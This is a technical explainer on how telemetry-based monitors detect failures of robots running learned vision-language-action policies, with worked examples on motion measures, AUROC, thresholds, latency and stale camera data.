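# Which failures telemetry-based monitors of deployed robots miss

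## What a deployed robot records and how a monitor uses it

Telemetry is a machine's record of its own operation. A robot's telemetry includes motor commands, joint positions and forces, software timing, fault codes, scores from inside its controller and a flag that marks each task as done or failed. A telemetry-based monitor is a program that reads these signals, during the work or afterwards, and raises an alarm when they point to a failure. Companies with many robots need such programs because they cannot post a person beside every machine. The monitor has no access to the result itself, so it can only detect failures that change the record. A robot can leave a job undone while every recorded value stays normal.

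Failures are harder to predict when a robot runs on a learned controller. Engineers program a conventional industrial robot motion by motion, and can name many of its likely faults in advance. A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model that turns observations into robot actions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), a kind of policy now entering warehouses and factories, take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) notes that VLAs remain highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and to the phrasing of the instruction, and that designers may find the resulting failures impossible to anticipate. Many monitors for policies look for departures from normal operation because no list of known faults would be complete.

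### One episode at a packing station

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. It has two Universal Robots UR7e arms and runs Pi0.5, a VLA that the team trained further on demonstrations of the task. The robot has to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a connector cable out of a bin full of similar bags, then put it into the free space of a cardboard box that already holds the product. Nothing may stick up above the product, because the box has to close flat.

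An episode is one attempt at the task, from its start to its recorded end. Here it begins with images from cameras on the robot's wrists and another camera on the work-cell. The policy turns these images into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced in one call. The arms expect 500 commands a second, so software fills in the steps between the policy's more widely spaced actions. While the arms carry out one chunk, the policy computes the next. One arm grasps a bag, lifts it so that the contents sink to the bottom, and inserts it into the cavity. The other arm pushes in any protruding parts and presses the bag flat. An episode can last at most one minute.

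In Erlangen, people assessed the results. For each failed episode in the two unconstrained trials, they wrote a short description of what went wrong, then sorted the descriptions into categories. In 65% of the failed episodes, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product, and in 23% the robot had grasped more than one bag (an episode could contain several errors). A robot that works unattended has no such observer, so a rule or model has to determine the outcome.

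### What each signal measures

The commands and joint readings are the most plentiful signals. Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* lists the values the arm's controller can send up to 500 times a second, including the target and actual position, velocity and current of every joint and the force at the tool. A gap between what the controller commanded (the target) and what the joint did (the actual value) can indicate a collision, an unexpected load or a mechanical fault. All of this is proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body. The bag and the box enter the record only through the forces they exert on the arm, and a sheet of paper exerts very little force.

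Timing and message status describe the software and its connections. The same guide lists a timestamp, the time the control program took for each cycle, the time it should have taken, and a safety status. The controller skips some output packages when it runs short of computing resources, so gaps in the record are most likely when the computer is overloaded, which is also when the data would be most useful for monitoring.

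Scores from inside the policy are calculations on the model's outputs or internal states. One of Agia's monitors, STAC, uses the overlap between successive action chunks. Suppose that the policy plans *h* actions, executes the first *k* and then plans again. The remaining *h* − *k* actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the beginning of the new one. STAC samples many possible plans at both points, computes a statistical distance *D* between the two sets over the shared moments, and adds up the distances as the episode goes on:

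score after *j* comparisons = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ

A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right accumulates a high score, because the score measures how much the policy's plans disagree over time. It does not measure whether the plans are good, so a policy that sticks to a wrong plan can still score low.

The success flag records the judgment of whatever sets it, and that judgment can be wrong. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a production line on which a trained success predictor sometimes failed to detect that the robot had completed its task. The opposite error produces a false success, an episode recorded as a success even though the robot did not complete its task.

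Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, a standardised format for robot-learning data, stores joint states, actions and timestamps in tables, and camera frames in separate video files. Its documentation lists the length, task and file location recorded for each episode. The list does not include the episode's outcome, so a team that wants this information has to decide how to obtain it.

Independent evidence of the result comes from sources such as a camera outside the robot's control loop, a quality check further down the line, or a customer's complaint. The production-line study reports the finished product's pass rate in quality control, which does not depend on the robot's success predictor. Such evidence often arrives late and covers only some episodes. The robot's own cameras are only partly independent, because they show the world from the viewpoint the policy relied on. Zhu and colleagues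 traced a large proportion of their failures to cameras with a poor view of the relevant objects, and a check on the same images would have the same weakness.

### From signal to response

A monitor computes a score from a signal, compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is too high. The alarm then leads to a response. In a short version of this process, the UR7e's controller computes a ratio for the deviation in joint position, and the arm makes a protective stop when the ratio reaches 1.0. This score measures the fault almost directly, because a joint that is far from its commanded position is already a problem.

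The distance is greater with a learned policy. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) adapt a method for checking conventional programs while they run to neural networks in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. In their version of the chain, instrumentation characterises the system's behaviour, a monitor compares the observations with an acceptable range, and a verdict can activate a fallback or an alert. They point out that developers cannot in general define a violation precisely for a deep learning system, so they have to monitor surrogates. A surrogate such as STAC's score is useful only to the extent that it rises when the task goes wrong.

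The chain can run in different places. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot system into four layers: physical, operating system and message software, perception and decisions, and cloud services and fleet data. Joint readings, message timing and policy scores come from the first three. A monitor on the robot can use them at full rate and stop the arm at once, as the protective stop does.

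Remote operators usually receive much less, and often only after the robot has asked for help. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, describes Nomagic, a warehouse-robot company whose VLA picks and packs orders for the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron. Older, conventional software around the VLA catches errors and enforces safety, and a robot that gets stuck calls for human help. Nomagic says the VLA has roughly halved the rate of these interventions, but that rate includes only problems that led to a call.

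Fleet analysis examines many episodes after they have ended. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which proposes a test suite for robot policies, recommends tracking the success rate over a moving window of 100 cycles, with a warning at a 5% decline and a critical alert at 10%. This can reveal gradual deterioration that no single episode would show. However, the rate is calculated from recorded outcomes, so every failure recorded as a success raises it.

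### How to measure a monitor

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of failed episodes on which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes on which it does. Failed episodes without an alarm are misses. Agia counts an alarm at any moment of a failed episode as a detection. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a detection only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the moment an annotator marked as the start of the failure. This stricter rule can lower the same monitor's recall, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can have a short detection time and still be useless if it raises alarms on very few episodes, or instantly on all of them.

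AUROC measures how well a score ranks failures above successes, before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A score can have a high AUROC even if it is useless for some failures. For example, if it ranks four fifths of the failures above all successes and does no better than chance on the rest, its AUROC is 0.9.

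Developers usually have more recorded successes than failures, and a conformal threshold needs only successes. For each task, the surgical-robot study recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of these as the threshold. If one more successful run takes place under the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the other 19 to have the highest score, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 1 in 20, or 5%.

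That 5% is an average over all possible sets of 19 runs. For about one set in seven (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135), more than 10% of later successes will exceed the limit. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. *Foresight* (2026), which proposes a monitor for long manipulation tasks, states that the guarantee depends on the calibration data matching deployment. Because the calculation uses no failed runs, the guarantee implies nothing about recall. Agia makes the same point about STAC and adds that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

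Estimates of recall on real robots often come from very few runs. Agia tested STAC on a mobile robot that pushes a chair, with 10 failed and 10 successful episodes. STAC detected eight of the failures and raised one false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for its recall, based on those 10 failures, is about 44% to 97%.

### Ten thousand episodes a day

A hypothetical fleet runs 10,000 episodes a day, of which 2% fail, and its monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The volume is plausible, since Nomagic claims two million successful picks a month for one customer, the fashion platform Zalando.

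| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed episodes | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Successful episodes | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

The operator sees 630 alarms, of which 140 (22%) are real, so a person who checks them all will spend most of the day on episodes in which nothing went wrong. The 60 missed failures are among the 9,370 episodes without an alarm, and nothing on the operator's screen distinguishes them from the successes. Checking every alarm shows how many were false, but calculating recall also requires the number of missed failures, which the operator can estimate only from episodes without alarms.

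Overall accuracy is of little help, because this monitor classifies 94.5% of episodes correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would classify 98% correctly. Results from research test sets can also mislead, since these sets contain a far higher share of failures than a working fleet would produce. The surgical-robot evaluation used 320 failed and 80 successful runs. On that mixture, a monitor with the same 70% recall and 5% false-alarm rate would raise 224 true alarms and 4 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be real.

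### Why a monitor misses a failure

The 60 misses in the example can have different causes, and each needs a different remedy. In some cases the signal contains no trace of the failure. Suppose a cable slips out of the bag in Erlangen and lands on the product, at a spot neither arm touches afterwards. The joints follow the same path as in a good episode, with the same currents, so no analysis of the joint readings will find the cable. To catch this failure, the operator needs another sensor or a check on the finished box.

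In other cases the failure leaves a trace in the recorded data, but the monitor's score doesn't include it. An arm that stalls halfway through its task is easy to see in a plot of joint positions. But STAC measures only the disagreement between successive plans, and a policy that keeps producing the same output has almost none. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected 44% of them. Agia then added a general-purpose vision-language model that assessed the robot's progress from video. The combination reached a recall of 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

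A monitor can also miss a failure because its threshold is too high. With the 19-run method, a single clumsy but successful run sets the threshold for all later episodes, and a failure with a slightly lower score raises no alarm. A lower threshold would catch that failure but cause more false alarms. With 9,800 successes a day, each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 98 alarms a day to the operator's queue.

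Computing AUROC separately for each type of failure helps developers tell these causes apart. A high AUROC with low recall indicates that the threshold is at fault. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the score does not separate this type of failure from success, either because the signal contains no trace of the failure or because the score discards it. Developers can then try other scores on the same signal. If one of them works, the signal does contain a trace. Each unsuccessful attempt makes a trace less likely but cannot rule it out.

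## Speed, jerk and other signals in the robot's motion

At each time step, a policy sends the motors a list of numbers, one for each joint or direction of movement. A program placed between the policy and the motors can read these numbers without access to the model, so the same monitor can work with very different policies. Gupta (2026) describes such a monitor, SafeContract, in *How VLAs Fail Differently* and tests which properties of the commands correlate with task failure. Robot software often lacks even simple checks on these commands. For example, according to Gupta, the deployment script of OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA, passes the model's raw outputs to the motors without checking their range.

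SafeContract stores a minimum position, maximum position and maximum velocity for each joint. It clips commands outside the position range, shortens steps that are too large, and clips again because shortening a step can put the command back outside the range. It logs the time, joint and size of each violation. The whole process takes about 13 microseconds per command.

SafeContract derives its limits from demonstrations. It sets the position limits with the conformal method, and each joint's velocity limit at the 99th percentile of the step-to-step changes. Limits that engineers choose by hand can be badly wrong. Gupta found that a common choice cut off a significant fraction of the movements that experts had made.

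### Formulas for motion

In the table, *a*ₜ is the command at time step *t*, *d*ₜ = *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁ is the movement since the previous step, and Δ*t* is the time between steps.

| Measure | Formula | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | *lowest* ≤ *a*ₜ ≤ *highest*, for each joint | Reaching outside the permitted range |
| Velocity limit | −*v* ≤ *d*ₜ / Δ*t* ≤ *v*, for each joint | Sudden leaps, dangerous speed |
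| Jerk | *j*ₜ = (*a*ₜ − 3*a*ₜ₋₁ + 3*a*ₜ₋₂ − *a*ₜ₋₃) / Δ*t*³ | Jolting motion |
| Reversal rate | Share of steps and joints with *d*ₜ × *d*ₜ₋₁ < 0 | Wavering between options |
| Similarity of successive movements | (*d*ₜ · *d*ₜ₋₁) / (‖*d*ₜ‖ ‖*d*ₜ₋₁‖) | Frequent changes of course |
| Stall detection | Number of consecutive steps with ‖*d*ₜ‖ below a small threshold | A robot that has stopped moving |

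Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Gupta summarises it over an episode as a root mean square, which gives large jolts extra weight. The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if the robot reverses direction. This measure uses movements the policy has already commanded, whereas STAC compares plans for future movements.

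Suppose a joint passes through the positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, one per time step. Its largest step is 1, it never reverses, and its jerk is 3 − 3×2 + 3×1 − 0 = 0. If it goes 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the steps are just as large, so a velocity limit gives the same result for both sequences. But the joint reverses twice, and its jerk is 1 − 3×0 + 3×1 − 0 = 4. A joint that stays at 0 triggers only the stall detector. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 produces the same values whether the arm is moving towards the correct box or the wrong one.

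Results depend on how the signals are calculated. Gupta defines the reversal rate as the share of cases in which "the action changes sign". On one of the two test tasks, the commands are positions between 0 and 512 and never change sign, so Gupta presumably means the sign of the movement, as in the table. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which uses smoothness to train policies, explicitly counts reversals of velocity and distinguishes the average over all joints from the count for the worst joint. On a robot with 14 joints, one joint that reverses at every step raises the average rate by only 7 percentage points.

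Jerk is particularly sensitive to noise and sampling. At 50 commands a second, the division by Δ*t*³ used to calculate it multiplies every small irregularity by 125,000. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) therefore calculates jerk from the commands, which contain no sensor noise. It measures vibration separately, from the recorded joint velocities, because an arm can shake even when its commands are smooth. A monitor that reads only the commands will miss this shaking.

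### Three policies on two simulated tasks

Gupta, an independent researcher and the study's only author, tested three policies in simulation. Two of them, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, performed PushT, a two-dimensional task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Each ran from the same 200 starting situations. The third, ACT, controlled ALOHA, a two-armed robot with 14 joints, for 50 episodes of passing a cube from one arm to the other. Gupta ran these 450 episodes, then another 450 with SafeContract enforcing its limits. Although the paper calls the three policies VLAs, none follows written instructions.

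All three policies failed often enough for a comparison. Without SafeContract, VQ-BeT succeeded in 56.5% of episodes, Diffusion Policy in 58% and ACT in 62%. Gupta then calculated AUROCs from 100 episodes for each PushT policy and 50 for ACT. Confidence intervals, which the paper gives for two of the measures, are in brackets.

| Measure | VQ-BeT (PushT) | Diffusion Policy (PushT) | ACT (ALOHA) |
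|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 [0.88–0.97] | 0.79 [0.69–0.88] | 0.91 [0.79–0.99] |
| Jerk | 0.88 [0.81–0.94] | 0.41 [0.30–0.54] | 0.69 [0.54–0.84] |
| Similarity of movements | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The reversal rate is the only measure that ranks failures well for all three policies. Gupta calls it a universal predictor, but the evidence covers only three policies and two simulated tasks. The result does have a plausible explanation, which is that a policy that cannot determine how to continue moves back and forth instead of making progress. The paper does not report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, so an operator cannot tell from it how many failures a reversal alarm would catch.

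It is also unclear how early such an alarm would come, because Gupta calculated each measure over a whole episode. Simulators often stop an episode as soon as the task succeeds and let a failing one run until time is up. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that this difference in length can distort a test. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, successful episodes took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and the number of steps alone had an AUROC of 1.000. Four failure detectors had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.63 when they were compared on only the first five planning steps.

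Unlike a maximum or a total, a rate such as Gupta's does not automatically grow with the length of an episode. However, it includes what the robot did after the attempt had gone wrong. If a robot knocks the block out of reach and then moves back and forth until the time limit, its reversal rate will be high, but an alarm based on that rate would come too late to help.

### Why some policies fail jerkily and others smoothly

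Gupta attributes the differences in jerk to how each policy produces its actions. VQ-BeT chooses from a codebook, a finite list of typical movements learned during training. When it switches between entries, the command can jump. A policy that rates two entries about equally may switch between them repeatedly, which causes both jerk and reversals. On PushT, the average jerk of VQ-BeT was 2.7 times that of Diffusion Policy.

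Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a sequence of actions over several passes. Agia notes that training such a policy on whole sequences encourages consistency over time. The refinement smooths out jumps between neighbouring actions in bad plans as well as good ones. ACT produces actions in chunks that are smooth internally, but the command can jump between chunks. This would explain ACT's intermediate jerk AUROC of 0.69.

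The explanation is plausible, but Gupta did not test it directly, for instance by checking whether the jolts coincide with changes of codebook entry. ACT also performed a different task with a different robot, so the task could explain why it fell between the other two policies. Jerk can also have causes unrelated to the quality of the policy's decisions. In *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), policies tested on real robots computed the next chunk of actions while the arm was still moving. One existing method for joining the chunks left gaps that raised the jerk and occasionally made the arm move backwards.

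A much larger simulation study, *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to check Gupta's rule with the task held constant. It covers 96,000 attempts by four VLAs to pick up an object with the same robot. One of the VLAs, SpatialVLA, uses discrete actions. Two others, π0 and GR00T-N1.6, turn noise into continuous actions by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The jerk of the commands had an AUROC of 0.69 for SpatialVLA and 0.56 for each of the flow-matching models, consistent with Gupta's rule.

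On a second task, moving one object close to another, the order was different, with 0.40 for SpatialVLA, 0.49 for π0 and 0.64 for GR00T-N1.6. There were only 246 to 342 episodes per model, but the change from the first task is large. Gupta recommends choosing a monitor to suit the policy's architecture. An operator who did so here would have relied on jerk for SpatialVLA, and on the second task it would usually have ranked failures below successes. A monitor therefore needs testing on both the policy and the task it will watch. Kanwal and colleagues did not include the reversal rate, Gupta's best measure, so it has yet to be tested on this scale.

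### Speed limits and physical harm

Velocity violations predicted failure poorly for Diffusion Policy and ACT. For Diffusion Policy the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that successful episodes tended to contain more violations than failed ones. Gupta attributes this to larger and more confident movements in successful episodes. A policy that has located the block can push it in long, fast strokes, while one that hasn't may make small movements that never approach the velocity limit. The effect is uncertain because Gupta gives no confidence interval for it, and the interval for jerk, which had the same AUROC on the same number of episodes, includes 0.5.

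SafeContract's limits also make violations common in ordinary work. They are set at the 99th percentile of the demonstrations, so the demonstrations themselves exceed them in 1% of their movements. With 14 joints, a flawless demonstration would produce a violation about once every seven time steps. A count of violations measures how much fast movement an episode contains, and many tasks require fast movement.

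Speed limits are still useful, because a collision at half the speed involves a quarter of the kinetic energy, whether or not the robot was doing the right task. A limit meant to reduce harm from collisions should be based on the forces that people and equipment can withstand, since a percentile of the demonstrations shows only what is unusual. Gupta presents SafeContract as monitoring infrastructure and does not claim that it guarantees safety.

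Enforcing a limit can also interfere with the task. In Gupta's tests, the success rate fell by 1 percentage point for Diffusion Policy, 2 for VQ-BeT and 6 for ACT. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Gupta concludes that enforcement does no measurable harm. But with 50 episodes per condition, the ACT result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of 13.

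### Smooth movement towards the wrong result

ACT failed in 19 of its 50 episodes without SafeContract, and Gupta attributes these failures to wrong actions that look physically valid. Every command in such an action can stay within every limit. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which introduced STAC, gives the example of a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Whether an action is right depends on the scene and the instruction as well as the movement, as Gupta acknowledges, so no analysis of commands alone can determine whether it is right.

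Failures that can occur without unusual motion are fairly common. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sorted the failures of two VLAs by type. In three sets of simulated episodes, the robot went for the wrong target in 9% to 14% of failures and made a placement or insertion error in 10% to 16%. On a real robot, 11% of failures were placement or insertion errors and none involved a wrong target. The study did not measure how smoothly the robots moved in these cases, so the percentages only indicate where a motion-based monitor is likely to have trouble.

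Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. Engineers watched 908 simulated episodes that had counted as successes and rated each as high, medium or low quality. The team then compared the successes with failed episodes on several measures of motion, including the average third difference of the commands, which is jerk without the division by Δ*t*³.

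When π0 had to pick up an object, this measure was higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen high-quality success in 90% of comparisons. The figure dropped to 60% for medium-quality successes and 34% for low-quality ones. Low-quality successes made up more than half of π0's successes on this task, and included episodes in which the robot dropped the object several times before lifting it. An alarm based on jerk would therefore often go off during clumsy successes and miss failures with smoother motion.

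Some failures looked smooth because the robot hardly moved. With OpenVLA, the robot often stood still when it failed, possibly because the model had not located the object, so it received excellent smoothness scores. With SpatialVLA, the robot frequently got stuck early in a failed attempt, which lowered the average instability for the whole episode. Valle and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of motion, as a stall detector does. A stall detector was useless on PushT, but Gupta notes that the task may not produce stalls. In the study that sorted failures by type, being stuck or making no progress accounted for 12% of failures on the real robot and up to 30% in simulation.

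SpatialVLA usually came to rest in successful episodes too, after finishing the task. A stall detector cannot distinguish these stops from stalls in failed episodes using motion alone. It also needs information about whether the task is complete.

These measures can also miss an object's final state. When the task was to move one object near another, the engineers rated some episodes low because the object ended up in the wrong orientation, which would matter for an open bottle of water. The robot's path gave little indication of the object's orientation, and when the team excluded these episodes, many of the measures agreed better with the ratings for π0.

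### What position adds

Motion measures describe how a robot moves and ignore where it goes. Kanwal and colleagues' method, VoxelSBFL, does the opposite. It borrows a technique from software testing, where a line of code that runs mostly in failed tests becomes a suspect. VoxelSBFL divides the space around the robot into small cubes and records which of them the tool entered in each episode. One of the simpler formulas for scoring a cube is:

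suspicion = *f* / (*f* + *s*)

Here *f* is the share of failed episodes that entered the cube, and *s* is the share of successful episodes that did. If 30% of failures and 10% of successes entered it, its suspicion is 0.75. The method then ranks all the cubes, and a new episode gets the rank of the most suspicious cube it enters.

Kanwal and colleagues tried 34 formulas and compared the best with earlier motion measures. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four VLAs. They reused the maps from the first task unchanged for the second.

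| Measure | Picking up an object | Moving one object near another |
|---|---:|---:|
| Position (best formula on the first task) | 0.704 | 0.572 |
| Jerk of the tool's path | 0.655 | 0.617 |
| Progress towards object and goal | 0.756 | 0.871 |

Position added some information on the first task. A smooth path can lead to a region where the policy usually fails, and a map of past failures can reveal this when jerk does not. For EO1, the fourth VLA, though, jerk did better than position (0.70 against 0.67). Every episode in the main dataset has 80 recorded positions, so episode length could not indicate the outcome. But the scores use complete paths, and the study did not test whether a warning would come before the failure.

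The maps also need many episodes with known outcomes. The 0.704 figure comes from maps built on 1,800 or 3,600 episodes each. With 200 episodes the average was 0.653, about the same as for jerk, which requires no map. On the second task the maps did worse than jerk, and for SpatialVLA they scored 0.51, close to guessing. A region that is risky in one task may be harmless in another, so a robot that often changes tasks would need new maps each time.

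Kanwal and colleagues stress that a suspicious cube is associated with failure but may not cause it. The tool normally goes where the object is, so a map may largely reflect which object positions the policy handles poorly. The map also cannot distinguish a gripper that closes on an object from one that closes on air in the same place.

The progress measure did best on both tasks. It checks whether the tool is getting closer to the object and then to the goal, which is close to checking the result. A simulator can supply the positions of the object and the goal, but on a real robot another system has to estimate them, usually from camera images. Valle and colleagues consider the measure largely unsuitable outside simulation. A robot may also have to move away from its goal for a while to get around an obstacle, and the measure would penalize that detour.

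## Latency, lost messages and stale data

A camera image shows the scene at the moment of capture. The scene may change while the policy turns the image into an action chunk and the robot carries out the chunk. Timing data can show how old the policy's information was when the robot acted on it, and whether any messages were lost.

### One control cycle

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran π0.5, the VLA also used in Erlangen, on a two-armed robot. The model took 76 ms to compute an action chunk, and the network between the robot and the policy's computer added 10 to 20 ms. In the simplest version, the robot executed 25 actions from each chunk, one every 20 ms, and then waited for the next chunk. The table shows one image's progress through a similar cycle, with made-up but realistic times for the individual steps.

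| Time since capture | Step | Check |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 ms | Camera captures an image and attaches the time | Heartbeat from the camera program |
| 8 ms | Image reaches the policy's computer | Sequence number, deadline counter |
| 84 ms | Policy finishes an action chunk | Heartbeat from the policy program |
| 92 ms | Chunk reaches the robot | Timestamp check on the image |
| 100 ms | Arm starts the first action | Commanded against measured joint positions |
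| 580 ms | Arm starts the 25th action | Timestamp check on the image |

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs. If the heartbeats stop, the program has crashed or lost its connection. A deadline counter records how often the gap between two messages exceeds a limit, which detects a camera that has slowed down or stopped. Sequence numbers show when messages are lost. If image 4,815 arrives straight after image 4,812, two are missing. A timestamp check subtracts the capture time from the current time and rejects images that are too old.

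A robot needs several of these checks because each has gaps. Sequence numbers can't show that a stream has stopped completely, because a gap in the numbering appears only when a later message arrives. A program can also send heartbeats without doing its job. In a *quality of service demo* for ROS 2, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs, the sender stops publishing data but keeps signalling that it is alive. The receiver then reports repeated missed deadlines.

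In *ROS QoS*, Burek (2019) argued for adding deadlines, heartbeats and a maximum message age to ROS. Not every system supports all of these features. None of the current message layers in nano-ros, a ROS library for small computers, provides the full set of timing events, according to its documentation. The documentation advises developers to check for support and to write their own timeouts where it is missing.

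Default settings can also make data older. According to ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, a receiver by default keeps the last 10 messages in a queue. If a policy reads images more slowly than the camera sends them, the queue stays full and the policy always gets the oldest image. At 30 images a second, that image is about a third of a second old. New images still arrive on schedule, so the deadline counter stays at zero. A monitor can detect the dropped images from sequence numbers, but it can tell that the remaining ones are old only by checking timestamps.

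The age of data should be measured from the moment of capture. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines inference delay without observation latency, the delay before an image becomes available. An operator who relies on this definition will underestimate the age of the data.

### How delay causes failures

An object moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm in 200 ms. If the policy's image is 200 ms old, a gripper that closes where the image shows the object will close 10 cm behind it. By the 25th action in the table, the object would have moved 29 cm.

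Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give a formula for the average age of the image behind an action. Suppose that the robot executes *H* actions from each chunk and then pauses while the policy computes the next one, which takes *L* control steps:

average age = (*H* − 1) / 2 + *L* steps

If a policy outputs five actions per chunk and each step takes 50 ms, the observation behind each action is on average 2 steps, or 100 ms, old, even if the policy responds instantly. A latency of 100 ms doubles that average to 200 ms.

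Wen and colleagues tested three VLAs in simulation on tasks with moving targets, using 200 episodes per condition. With the target moving at 0.1 m/s, 100 ms of latency reduced π0.5's success at setting a bowl down on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, and its success at picking up a moving bowl from 86.5% to 74%. Placement success fell more largely because the bowl had to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moved 2 cm in 200 ms. When the targets were almost stationary, 200 ms of latency changed success by only a few percentage points.

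At 200 ms of latency, the pauses also slowed π0.5's approach to a moving basket by 34%, so the arm fell behind. Asynchronous inference removes the pauses by having the policy compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving. It raised π0.5's success on this task from 48.5% to 81.5% at the same latency, but GR00T N1.7's only from 30% to 32%.

Tests on a real robot showed the same trend, but with only five attempts per condition. Wen and colleagues ran another VLA, MolmoAct2, on an SO-101 arm. All attempts with stationary objects succeeded. When a small bag moved at 2 cm/s, the arm grasped and placed it in three of five attempts at 267 ms of latency and in none at 467 ms.

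Delay can also matter when only the robot moves. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the VLA π0 current joint readings but images that were three frames old. On LIBERO's ordinary simulated tasks, success fell from 92.6% to 76.2%. Wen and colleagues found a small effect with stationary targets, but their robot stood still while it waited, so the image of the arm stayed correct. In Yu and colleagues' test, the arm's position in the image did not match the joint readings.

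### Methods that compensate for delay

Asynchronous inference can cause the jolts between chunks described in the previous section. By the time a new chunk arrives, it is too late to run its first few actions, and the rest may follow a different plan from the old chunk.

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, does not change the actions that the arm will execute during the computation, and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. They tested it in 480 episodes of six real tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, and added 100 or 200 ms of latency in some episodes. With real-time chunking, the robot got through the tasks just as fast despite the added latency, but when it paused for each chunk instead, it became steadily slower. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with added latency, because the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger a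 protective stop.

An arm that shakes until it stops is easy to detect. With real-time chunking, however, the arm moved smoothly even when the delay had nearly tripled to about 300 ms. The motion measures from the previous section would show little sign of this delay, so an operator has to measure the latency itself.

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four ways of handling delays of up to 20 control steps. Among the methods that require training, the most robust was a version of real-time chunking that simulates delay during training. Another of the four, *VLASH* (2025), uses the previous chunk of actions to estimate where the robot will be when the new actions begin. This corrects the robot's position but provides no newer information about the objects around it. If someone moves a box during the computation, the policy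 cannot account for this until the next image.

### Why an average hides stalls

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 control cycles take 40 ms and the other 10 take 500 ms. The mean is:

(990 × 40 + 10 × 500) / 1,000 = 44.6 ms

Mean and 99th-percentile latency can both miss rare stalls. If 990 of 1,000 cycles take 40 ms and the other 10 take 500 ms, the mean is 44.6 ms, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 50 ms. The 99th percentile is only 40 ms. But during each of the 10 stalls, an object moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm. Counting the cycles longer than 100 ms would reveal all 10.

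These stalls may not be visible in the arm's motion either. Black and colleagues' policy produces actions in chunks of 50, enough for one second, so a robot running it asynchronously can keep moving through a 500 ms stall by using the actions it has left. The robot should therefore log the age of the image each executed action was based on.

The delay experiments mostly hold the delay constant, so they reveal little about occasional stalls. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), for example, added idle time to bring every delay to about 267 ms. Without that idle time, its delays on fixed hardware typically varied by no more than one control step. Delays could vary much more for a policy that shares a server or a wireless network with other robots.

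The response to an alarm needs testing too. Yu and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever images were too old or repeated. When every image was three frames late, the rule kept stopping the robot and its success rate fell to zero, compared with 76.2% when the robot kept going.

### Frozen images

A faulty camera program can keep sending its last image at the normal rate, each time with a new sequence number and timestamp. Heartbeats, deadlines, sequence numbers and timestamps all look normal, even though the policy receives no new visual information.

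In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) froze the image from one of a robot's two cameras at the start of an episode. In simulation, π0.5 and GR00T succeeded in 5.8% to 9.3% of episodes with a frozen scene camera and in at most 3.6% with a frozen wrist camera. On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten attempts with normal images, in five with a frozen scene camera and in none with a frozen wrist camera.

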